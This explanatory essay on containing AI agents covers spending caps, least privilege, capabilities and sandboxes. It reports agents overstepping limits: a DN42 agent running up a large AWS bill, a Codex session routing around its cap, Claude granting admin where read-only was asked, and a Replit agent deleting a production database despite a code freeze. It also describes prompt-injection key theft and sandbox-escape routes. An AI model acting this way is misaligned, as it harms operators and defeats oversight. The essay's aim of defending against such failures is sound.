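A hard cap is checked before an action runs and can block it, whereas an alert is sent after recorded spending passes a threshold and doesn't stop the spending. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should have hard caps unless the customer removes them, because a customer who is asleep won't see an email sent at midnight. Businesses may object that a cap can shut down a working application, but Willison expects most of them to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000.

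Alerts also arrive late because billing data arrives late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates the data behind its budget alerts at least once a day, and warns customers that costs may pass the threshold before they are notified. The delay can be expensive even without an agent. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a post on Google's forum, a student described a training job that led to a bill of £11,550 despite a £5 alert.

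In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network that runs mostly on small rented servers. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) documents the episode, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) covers the costs. The agent chose to use five machines with 48 processors each, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template, which duplicated the whole installation. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

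A spending cap or alert that uses delayed data allows overspending roughly equal to the spending rate multiplied by the delay. The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour on average, so a cap using ten-minute-old data would have let it overspend by about $45.

AWS customers can also set a budget alert to trigger an action, such as shutting down machines. The delay still applies. AWS also warns that its automatic scaling service may restart a stopped machine or launch a replacement unless a second action removes the permission to do so. InfoQ recommends watching launches instead of costs, because the provider's activity log records a new machine within minutes.

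A prepaid balance caps spending only if it doesn't refill automatically. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent belonging to the head of the billing company Maxio wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. The agent's wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026).

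### What the providers offer

Hard caps became much more common in 2026. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes an alert that leaves traffic running and a hard limit that makes requests fail. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that its monthly caps use quick cost estimates because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* announces a similar cap for Gemini models, which takes effect after about ten minutes. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar limit for a single agent session.

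| Control | What it covers | At the limit | Possible overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS budget alert | Costs the customer chooses to track | Sends a message | Everything until someone responds |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, per month | Pauses new use of the service | Requests in progress, reporting delays and resources already running |
| Google Gemini cap | One project, per month | Blocks Gemini requests | About ten minutes of use |
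| OpenAI hard limit | A project or organization, per month | Refuses requests | A small amount |
| Anthropic session budget | One agent session | Pauses the session | One model request per thread |

Google Cloud's caps cover its model services and two services that run customers' code on demand. They don't cover ordinary rented machines, so they wouldn't have stopped a bill like the DN42 operator's. In September 2026, AWS announced a broader limit that pauses a whole project for the rest of the month. AWS released it to a limited number of customers at first. It sends warnings at 50, 75 and 90 percent of the limit (Heaton, 2026, *A billing alert is not a spending limit*). On 1 December, AWS also announced spending limits for Bedrock, its service for running AI models (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*).

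Monthly caps are better suited to managing a company's accounts than to limiting one night's work. With a $600 monthly cap, a runaway agent can spend the full amount on the first night. A session budget is closer to what the developer needs, and pausing preserves the agent's sandbox and history. But Anthropic's budget covers only model tokens, web searches and the session's running time, so it wouldn't include machines that the agent rented from another company.

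An agent can also continue through a route that the cap doesn't cover. In July 2026, a user of OpenAI's Codex reported in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* that a session had used up its subscription allowance, then written scripts that called a pay-per-use service directly. The session spent $453 in a day, even though the subscription limit had worked.

Users should test a cap before relying on it. In the forum post *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer describes having treated project budgets as hard limits across dozens of projects. After noticing a change on the settings page, the customer tested a project with a $1 budget, exceeded it, and received only a warning email. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought hard limits back on 22 July 2026.

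Unlike all of these, Anthropic's task budgets give the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens, which it can use to finish its work in an orderly way. Anthropic calls the budget a "soft hint, not a hard cap", so it can help a working agent plan but doesn't contain a runaway one. Anthropic also warns that a budget far too small for the task may lead the model to decline the task or stop early.

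### Reserving and settling

Even a budget check before every action can fail when several agents spend at once. Suppose ten sub-agents share a $40 budget and have spent $39 of it. Each prepares a 70-cent request and checks the balance before any of the new charges appear there. All ten find that $1 remains and go ahead, bringing the total to $46.

The problem gets worse as the balance gets older. If ten sub-agents each make a request every 20 seconds and the balance is ten minutes old, they can make 300 requests before the first cost appears. At 70 cents each, those requests cost $210, against a budget of $40.

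To prevent this, a budget program can set money aside before each request:

1. It calculates the most the request could cost.
2. It adds that amount to the money already spent and the money reserved for other requests. If the sum is more than the budget, it refuses the request. Otherwise it records the reservation.
3. It sends the request.
4. When the response arrives, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost and releases the difference.

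The check and the reservation must be a single operation, so that no other request can read the balance between them. With the same ten requests, the first reservation brings the total to $39.70. The second would bring it to $40.40, so the program refuses it and the other eight.

The maximum cost is usually easy to work out, because the program can count the tokens in the prompt and cap the length of the response. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 100,000 tokens of input and at most 8,000 of output costs no more than 70 cents. If the response has only 2,000 tokens, the actual cost is 55 cents and the program releases the other 15 cents. A very high cap reserves money that other agents could use, while a low one may cut off a useful answer.

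A rented machine needs a larger reservation because its charges continue after the request. If it costs 50 cents an hour and the broker will shut it down after eight hours, the broker should reserve $4 at launch. Without a shutdown time, the total cost has no upper limit, so the broker can't reserve enough to guarantee covering it.

Many current products check spending before a request and add the cost afterward. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a proxy that does this for each developer, so parallel requests can all pass the same check. In Anthropic's session budgets, every thread may finish its current request, so ten threads can overshoot by ten requests. Docker checks between turns and can overshoot in a similar way. This is usually reasonable, because a few extra model requests cost a few dollars and the operator can set the cap slightly low. A few extra machine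 launches or payments may cost much more, so it is worth reserving the money before those actions.

The program also needs a rule for responses that never arrive. The provider may or may not have charged for them, so the safe choice is to keep the reservation until someone can check. Anthropic's gateway estimates a cost for interrupted responses, so a program can't avoid the cap by cancelling requests early. If the gateway can't reach its database, it lets requests through by default. An administrator can reverse that setting, but then a database failure stops everyone's work. Docker keeps its counts in memory, so restarting its server gives a resumed session a fresh allowance.

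### One budget for many agents

Sub-agents need to share a budget for the same reason they need to share a rate limit. In Docker, all agents that use the same named budget draw on one sum. Anthropic's session budget is also shared, but a budget on a deployment (a standing configuration that starts sessions) applies to each session separately. The gateway's group limits also apply per person, so a limit of $100 a day on a group of 20 contractors allows them $2,000 a day in total.

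A parent agent can instead divide its money in advance. With $40, it might give four sub-agents $5 each and keep $20. The budget program treats the $20 handed out as reserved, and each sub-agent returns any unspent money after it finishes and settles its costs. But a useful sub-agent that needs $6 may have to stop early.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. It had several limits and a monitoring system, but none of them could stop the orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out the causes in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

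The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS divided each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders. An old function in the program, Power Peg, had once done this. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order, so each parent order was in effect a budget of shares.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders for as long as it ran.

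In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff. The emails referred to SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

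Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this to SMARS. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had to buy back about $3.15 billion of other stocks it had sold.

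Many of the unmatched trades went into a holding account with a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could block orders. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. The early pace was probably slower, but an automatic check on the $2 million limit would still have stopped the orders long before the loss reached hundreds of millions.

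Knight relied on a monitoring program called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades. Senior staff noticed positions growing in the account when the market opened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Its reports also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account combined trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to find.

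Other controls also had gaps. A limit on prices didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened, so it didn't cover any of the 212 orders. Position limits for some trading groups didn't count orders that Knight had sent but not yet completed, which is the same mistake as checking a balance without counting reservations. Knight could automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group, but not SMARS.

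SMARS kept trading while the engineers tried to find the fault. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect the system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too.

### What a broker must check before an order goes out

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC adopted the market access rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), nearly two years earlier. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop an order before it goes out if the order:

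- would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- falls outside set limits on price or size, alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- appears to duplicate another order.

The broker must also check that the order complies with other regulations, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

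Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data in the live market by mistake. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders.

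The rule's checks would also work well in an agent's broker for cloud machines. A limit on total spending would include the cost of machines already running and requests still in progress. A size limit would block a request for a 48-processor machine when the job needs two processors. A duplicate check would have caught the DN42 agent when it applied the same template again. All three checks have to run between the agent and the cloud provider, as Knight's should have run between SMARS and the exchanges.

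FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes brokers that still rely on several separate controls without considering them together, or raise a limit for the day without making sure it is lowered again. A developer who raises the agent's budget from $40 to $100 for one large job can avoid the second mistake by setting the higher limit to expire the next morning.

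## Capabilities: limiting what a program can reach

The overnight agent could delete a customer database with one request, which would not exceed any of its budgets or rate limits. To lower h, the term in the damage formula for the most damage a single action can do, the developer has to restrict what the agent can reach.

Suppose the developer puts a rough price on the worst action that each permission allows. Losing the customer database would cost $500,000, losing colleagues' unfinished branches $20,000, and losing the agent's own copy of the project $200. An agent that can do all three has h = $500,000, even with a quota of one action. Taking away the cloud key lowers h to $20,000, and then restricting the repository token to one branch lowers it to $200. Restricting the token alone would leave h at $500,000, because h is the largest of the three figures, not their sum.

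With h at $200, a cap of 2,000 actions allows up to $400,000 of damage in theory. But the agent can destroy its copy only once, so the loss from deletions can't exceed the value of everything it can reach. Narrow permissions therefore limit the total loss as well as the worst single action. The limit on total loss doesn't apply to harm done to outsiders, such as a flood of requests to someone else's server.

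### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the rule of least privilege its standard form. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They wrote that the rule primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so it is useful even when the program isn't hostile. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

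They also recommended denying all access by default and listing what to allow. If the developer leaves something needed off that list, a command fails and somebody notices, whereas a gap in a list of what to forbid goes unnoticed until the agent uses it. An agent that is refused access may look for another route, but if the other routes are closed too, it wastes only time and tokens.

For the most sensitive operations, Saltzer and Schroeder suggested a lock with two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single mistake or deception can open it. For example, an agent could have the right to request a deletion while a separate program has the right to carry it out.

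### The confused deputy

Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program gets from the user who starts it, rather than being given them for a particular task. Many systems store these permissions in access control lists, which record who may use each file or other resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) observes that in practice these lists name user accounts rather than processes, because processes start and end too often for administrators to track. The developer's editor, the agent and a library's installation script therefore all count as the same user.

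Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, describes how this kind of authority destroyed a company's billing records. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file there called STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
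2. A user could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
3. Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system found that the compiler had permission for SYSX and allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

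The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, only so that it could write its statistics. The compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one to use for a given file.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting every file in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it. Rejecting BILL by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

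A capability avoids the problem by combining the name of a resource with permission to use it. The compiler would receive a capability for STAT when the staff installed it, and each user would supply a capability for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL couldn't supply a capability for it, so the compiler wouldn't need to inspect any names.

Ordinary Unix can do something similar. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives a solution in which a launcher with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file. A process can't reach another process's open files by guessing numbers, because the kernel looks up each number in the process's own table.

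Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different. Both can appear to hold the same information, sorted by resource in access lists and by program in capabilities. Miller and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how permissions are transferred while programs run, which a static table leaves out.

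An agent is also a deputy that works with the developer's authority, but it reads text written by strangers. An attacker could plant an instruction in a library's documentation to send the developer's login keys to an outside address. If the agent has ambient authority, the attacker only has to name the key file. If the agent has only the capabilities for its task, naming the file doesn't give it access.

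Capabilities don't stop an agent from misusing the access it has. Hardy's compiler had fixed code that always used one capability for statistics and another for debugging output, but a model decides which capability to use each time, and planted text can influence that decision. An agent with capabilities for both a private file and a public website can still copy the file to the website.

### Handing over access and taking it back

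Two computer scientists at MIT set out the idea of capabilities in 1966, for machines that ran many people's programs at once. In their design, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and recorded whether the program could read, write or execute it. Programs referred to entries only by their position in the list, so they couldn't invent new ones. A program could give another program a copy of an entry with the same rights or fewer. One intended use was debugging. The programmer's tools would run a faulty program with a shorter list so that its mistakes couldn't damage permanent files, and the overnight agent needs the same protection from the tests it runs.

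Saltzer and Schroeder identified three weaknesses in a simple version of this scheme. An owner who has given away a capability can't take it back. The recipient can pass copies to others without the owner's knowledge. The owner would have to search the whole system for copies to find out who has access.

The usual answer to the first weakness is to give a program access to an intermediary instead of the resource itself. Saltzer and Schroeder credit an early version to Redell, and Miller and colleagues describe one built from ordinary capabilities. Suppose the overnight agent needs a test database. The broker creates a small forwarding program that holds the real capability, and gives the agent a capability for the forwarder only. Requests pass through until the broker switches the forwarder off. If the agent has given copies of its capability to ten sub-agents, they all lose access at the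 same moment, because every copy leads to the same forwarder.

Miller and colleagues also argue that people exaggerate the copying problem. A program can pass a capability only to a program it can already contact, so an agent with no connection to a stranger's server can't give that server anything. The third weakness is harder to remove, but a forwarder that logs requests at least records how people and programs use the access.

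Repository tokens and cloud keys resemble capabilities in that whoever presents one gets access. Unlike a file descriptor, they are plain text. An agent can print one in a log, include it in a prompt or save it to the repository, and anyone who reads it can use it. Many also give access to a whole account instead of one resource. It is safer for the broker to keep these credentials and give the agent a connection to a single service.

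### KeyKOS: capabilities for time and storage

In 1975, Tymshare began developing an operating system based entirely on capabilities, later called KeyKOS. It entered commercial use in 1983. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues explain in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that the company wanted accurate billing, continuous service and protection between customers who didn't trust each other. A KeyKOS program had no authority except through its capabilities, which were called keys. Only the kernel could read or create the data inside a key.

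To run, a program also needed a key to a meter, which held a fixed amount of processor time. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues write in *Security in KeyKOS* that the meter counted down as the program ran, and that at zero the program stopped without losing any data. Adding time to the meter let the program continue. The meter therefore limited total processor time, unlike Linux's cpu.max.

The owner of a meter could divide it into smaller ones, and time used on a smaller one also counted against every meter above it. With such a system, the developer could give the overnight agent four hours of processor time, and the agent could give one hour to a sub-agent. The sub-agents together couldn't use more than four hours, however many the agent started.

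Storage worked similarly. A department that had paid for a megabyte received a key to a "space bank" containing 256 pages of 4 KB each, which it could divide among smaller banks.

A program with read-only access to a folder might use it to obtain a key that allows writing to a file inside. KeyKOS addressed this with a special kind of key, the sense key, which weakened every key obtained through it so that access stayed read-only at every level.

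Hardy, who helped design KeyKOS, thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system. He warned that adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Mainstream systems have added them anyway, because people want to keep their existing programs.

### What mainstream systems offer

In Linux, "capabilities" are separate parts of the administrator's power, such as the privilege to load certain programs into the kernel. A program can have one without the rest. Unlike the capabilities described in this section, they don't identify a particular file or connection, so a container that drops all its Linux capabilities can still read every file that its user can read.

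Capsicum, a sandbox framework for FreeBSD, is much closer to the original idea. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues describe adding capabilities to Unix and adapting several FreeBSD utilities and the Chromium web browser to use them. A process can enter "capability mode", which neither it nor its children can leave. It then can't open files by name in the shared file system and has to use descriptors it already holds or receives from another process. Programs usually need changes to run this way. That suits a browser whose developers are willing to make them, but an agent runs whatever compilers and test tools a project uses, and those may not have been adapted.

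Other mechanisms restrict programs from the outside, with few or no changes to their code:

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp filter | Which system calls a process may make | It can't check a file name or network address, because the call contains only the location of that text in memory |
| Landlock | Access to files and folders, TCP ports, and some contact with other processes | Network traffic other than TCP, and which website a program contacts |
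| Namespaces | Which files, processes and network devices a process can find | The host's kernel, which every container shares |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside an imitation computer | Whatever folders, keys and network access the operator gives it |

The first three are features of Linux. Containers usually combine namespaces with a seccomp filter and control groups. Landlock is particularly useful on a developer's machine because an ordinary process can use it to restrict itself, and the restriction also applies to everything the process starts.

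Landlock enforces least privilege but doesn't completely remove ambient authority. A program still opens files in the permitted folders by name, so a tool like Hardy's compiler could write to the wrong one of two files it has permission to change.

### Sandlock

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp into a sandbox for the commands that an agent runs on a developer's machine. It needs no administrator rights, and each command can have its own policy.

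Sandlock uses the kernel to enforce every rule that is fixed before a program starts, including which folders the program can read or write, which ports it can use and which system calls it can never make. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on the particular request, such as whether the program may contact a given server or change a given web page. When the program makes a system call that needs such a decision, seccomp pauses the program and notifies the supervisor. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

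A program can exploit timing to get past the supervisor's check. Suppose it asks to connect to an approved address. The supervisor reads the address from the program's memory and approves it, but another thread replaces the address before the kernel reads the same memory. Sandlock's supervisor prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself.

The supervisor can also tighten a policy while a command runs. Installing libraries requires the network, but running tests often doesn't, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng caution that hostile code can rename a program to avoid detection by name. A developer who wants a firm boundary can run the installation and the tests as separate commands with different policies.

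Sandlock can reverse changes to files through a technique called copy-on-write:

1. The command asks to change or delete a file in its workspace.
2. The supervisor records the change in a separate folder and leaves the original alone.
3. When the command reads the file again, the supervisor gives it the changed version, so the command works normally.
4. When the command ends, the operator's policy merges the changes into the real workspace, discards them or keeps them for inspection.

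In the case Willison recorded, one mistaken command deleted a user's home directory. Under Sandlock, the kernel would have blocked deletions outside the permitted folders. If the policy had allowed writing to the three project folders, the supervisor could also have discarded the deletions inside them.

In tests on a workstation with a six-core processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. Over the overnight agent's 1,440 tool calls, Sandlock would add about 7 seconds, while starting a new Docker container for every call would add a little over 6 minutes. Either delay is acceptable over eight hours, so the difference matters more to a developer waiting for an answer. A database program ran at normal speed inside Sandlock, within measurement error. Having the supervisor handle each network message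 added about 35 microseconds to a round trip.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right actions, and it passed all ten. The checks covered straightforward cases, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, so they show that the rules work but not how well they resist a determined attack.

Sandlock doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel, which it shares with the host, or against information that leaks through side effects such as timing. Its copy-on-write covers only files, so it can't undo a sent email or a request to a cloud service. Its memory and process limits are weaker than those of control groups. It can check which pages a program requests over an encrypted connection only if the program trusts a special certificate. Wang and Zheng recommend using a small virtual machine instead when one machine runs hostile programs from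 several customers.

### ClawLess

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume in *ClawLess* that every agent will eventually turn malicious because it keeps reading untrusted text, and that it can mount sophisticated attacks. ClawLess therefore puts a second kernel, Google's gVisor, between the agent and the host. gVisor runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the agent's system calls itself, so the agent has a harder time reaching flaws in the host's kernel.

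In support of this design, Lu and colleagues count 37 published security flaws in Docker over ten years, five of them critical, and only one in gVisor. These counts probably overstate the difference in security, since more people use Docker and look for flaws in it. But the reasoning behind the design is sound, because an agent that can reach less of the host's kernel has fewer flaws to exploit.

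ClawLess has a permission called "visible", which lets an agent refer to a password or key without reading it. The agent can then use a service that requires the key, but can't copy the key into a message. Other rules depend on what has already happened. For example, an agent may send data to the network until it reads a sensitive file, after which ClawLess blocks outgoing data. A fixed policy would have to forbid either reading the file or sending data from the start. Scripts that the agent downloads run in an inner sandbox, whose permissions can't exceed the agent's own. A program checks the policies for contradictions before ClawLess applies them.

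Lu and colleagues report no measurements of speed or of resistance to attack. They check system calls through a tracepoint, a kernel feature meant for observing calls, and don't explain how a failed check stops a call already under way. They also have to assume that gVisor has no flaws, though they acknowledge that no software is flawless. ClawLess has the more cautious design, but there is better evidence that Sandlock works in daily use. A developer can get much of the benefit of both by running Sandlock inside a virtual machine.

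### The overnight agent with narrower permissions

The developer can now replace the agent's original permissions:

| Original permission | Replacement | Worst remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| A shell with the developer's permissions | A sandboxed shell under a separate account, with write access only to a copy of the repository and the scratch volume | The agent ruins the copy |
| Access to the package mirror | Downloads only, through the proxy | A malicious library runs inside the sandbox |
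| A token for all the team's code | A helper program that adds changes to one branch and can't delete or overwrite earlier versions | Bad changes wait on that branch for review |
| A cloud key | No key; the broker rents test machines from a fixed template | The agent wastes the night's cloud budget |
| Deletion of anything in cloud storage | Requests to a service that can restore what it removes | A resource is unavailable until someone restores it |

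The harness runs outside the sandbox because it needs the model provider's key, which the agent's commands should never be able to read.

The deletion service belongs to a different account from the agent's. It could handle each request as follows:

1. The agent submits the identifier of one resource.
2. The service checks that the broker created the resource for this job. If not, it leaves the resource alone and adds the request to a list for the morning.
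3. It moves the resource to a holding area that the agent can't reach.
4. A separate program deletes the contents of the holding area for good after seven days.

Storing deleted data for a week costs money, and restoring it doesn't undo the hours when it was missing. The check in step 2 therefore matters as much as the holding area. Without the check, the agent could take the customer database offline all night, even though nobody would lose any records.

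With these permissions, a broken package mirror at midnight does less damage. The agent retries the download, then looks for the library on a public site, but the proxy blocks the request. It searches for a database and finds only the test copy, which contains invented customers. The agent may have accomplished nothing by morning, but h has fallen from $500,000 to roughly $200, plus whatever the broker lets it spend.

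An agent limited to a single branch can still cause wider damage in two ways. First, many teams have a build system that automatically tests every new change, often with its own passwords for deploying software. If the agent saves a malicious test to its branch, the build system may run the test with those passwords, which makes the build system a confused deputy. Builds of this branch should therefore run without the passwords. Second, the developer may run the agent's code outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full permissions, so the developer has to read the changes before running them the next morning.

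### Unpredictable tasks and imperfect kernels

Critics of narrow permissions point out that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two reasonable permissions together leak a secret. A user asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and then publish the project. The file contains a secret key, so the agent publishes the key too. They observed Claude 4.5 Haiku doing this. Blocking the network would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from publishing the project as the user asked.

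One proposal is to set permissions for each tool call. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around every operation that affects files or the network, and a program analyses the tool's code to check that every such operation has one. The agent's software then sends a policy with each call, which might allow writing to only one folder. An early trial on a real tool server found unprotected operations. Someone, or another model, must still predict what each call will need and write a suitable policy, though the prediction is easier because the task is clearer by then.

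The overnight task is also more predictable than most. To repair tests, the agent needs the project, its libraries and a place to run the tests. If it needs something else, it can leave a request and work on another test until morning.

A related objection is that strict sandboxes break legitimate work, and Adam and colleagues expect users to switch them off quickly when that happens. Asking a person to approve every action also fails, because people tire of the questions and stop reading them. Wang and Zheng's results with Sandlock are moderately encouraging, since common tools, including Python and the test runner pytest, ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. They haven't tested less common tools, though, so a developer will probably need to spend some time adjusting the list.

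Whether that time is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose narrow permissions ruin one night's work in ten, and each ruined night costs $200. The average loss is $20 a night. If broad permissions carry a 1 in 10,000 chance per night of losing the $500,000 database, the expected loss is $50 a night. The probabilities are guesses, but they show why preventing a rare disaster can justify regular inconvenience. If an agent can reach nothing valuable, looser permissions are better by the same calculation.

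The last objection is that sandboxes have flaws. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent could read about an unpatched flaw in Docker online and use it to escape. Using a virtual machine and installing patches quickly both make this harder. New protective software adds its own risk, as the failure of Anthropic's network filter showed, and Sandlock's 7,000 lines of code have had much less use than the kernel features they rely on.

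Permissions enforced elsewhere don't depend on the sandbox. An agent that escapes onto the host still can't delete the customer database if the cloud key was never on that machine. The branch restriction also holds if the repository server enforces it and the helper's token works only for that branch. The developer should therefore run the agent on a machine with no other keys and keep the broker and the deletion service elsewhere.

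## Why agents hold more authority than their tasks need

Narrowing the overnight agent's permissions might take the developer an evening. Many developers skip that work and start the agent under their own account, because broad permissions work immediately and cause no harm until something goes wrong.

### What an agent inherits

An agent that runs under the developer's account can read all of the developer's files, which often include cloud keys, private keys for logging in to other computers, and tokens left over from earlier jobs. Command-line tools look for such files automatically. If the agent runs the cloud provider's standard tool, the tool finds the developer's key and the provider treats the request as the developer's own. The agent then has the developer's role, the set of permissions that the provider attaches to a person or program, without having read the key.

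On company servers, agents often inherit their permissions from a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked the identity of a financial firm's customers. Its tools had broad service-account permissions because the firm's identity system couldn't tie a credential to one agent's task. No tool had misused the access, but the agent could do more than any single check required, and the firm's access review contained no justification for the extra access.

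A project the agent opens can also gain the developer's authority. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw, a stranger could put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code would run it at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had consented to anything.

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, inherits less authority from its user. The user's credentials stay outside the agent's virtual machine, and each session gets a token with fewer rights. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's access. The company hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users.

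### Why people grant more

Narrow permissions take effort to set up and maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network or host access break the isolation.

People also don't know in advance what access a task will need, and having a model predict those needs doesn't solve the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that a task required and granted access it didn't need. Agents make similar mistakes when they set up permissions for others. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to provide read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. According to Anthropic, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions caught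 the mismatch.

Alternatively, an agent can start with few permissions and have a person approve each risky action. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, nobody can start a large task and walk away this way. The overnight agent makes 1,440 tool calls, and an approval request at midnight would leave it idle until morning.

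Even when people are present, they stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93 percent of them, and by August the figure was 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Anthropic found better evidence in the study with planted dangerous commands, where paid testers blocked about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that wouldn't explain the decline.

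Tired users then grant permanent permissions to avoid further questions. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules such as allowing any Python program, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or contact a server. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

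Frequent approval requests make people careless, so fewer would help. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets it read files and change those in the project folder, but blocks network access by default. Approval requests fell by 84 percent. The sandbox also limits what a careless approval can expose.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

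The freeze was an instruction to the model. The database didn't enforce it, or the deletion would have failed. Lemkin objected that nobody could use a tool in production if it ignored orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the complaint but described the failure as a problem of access. An agent working in development had deleted production data, which he wrote "should never be possible".

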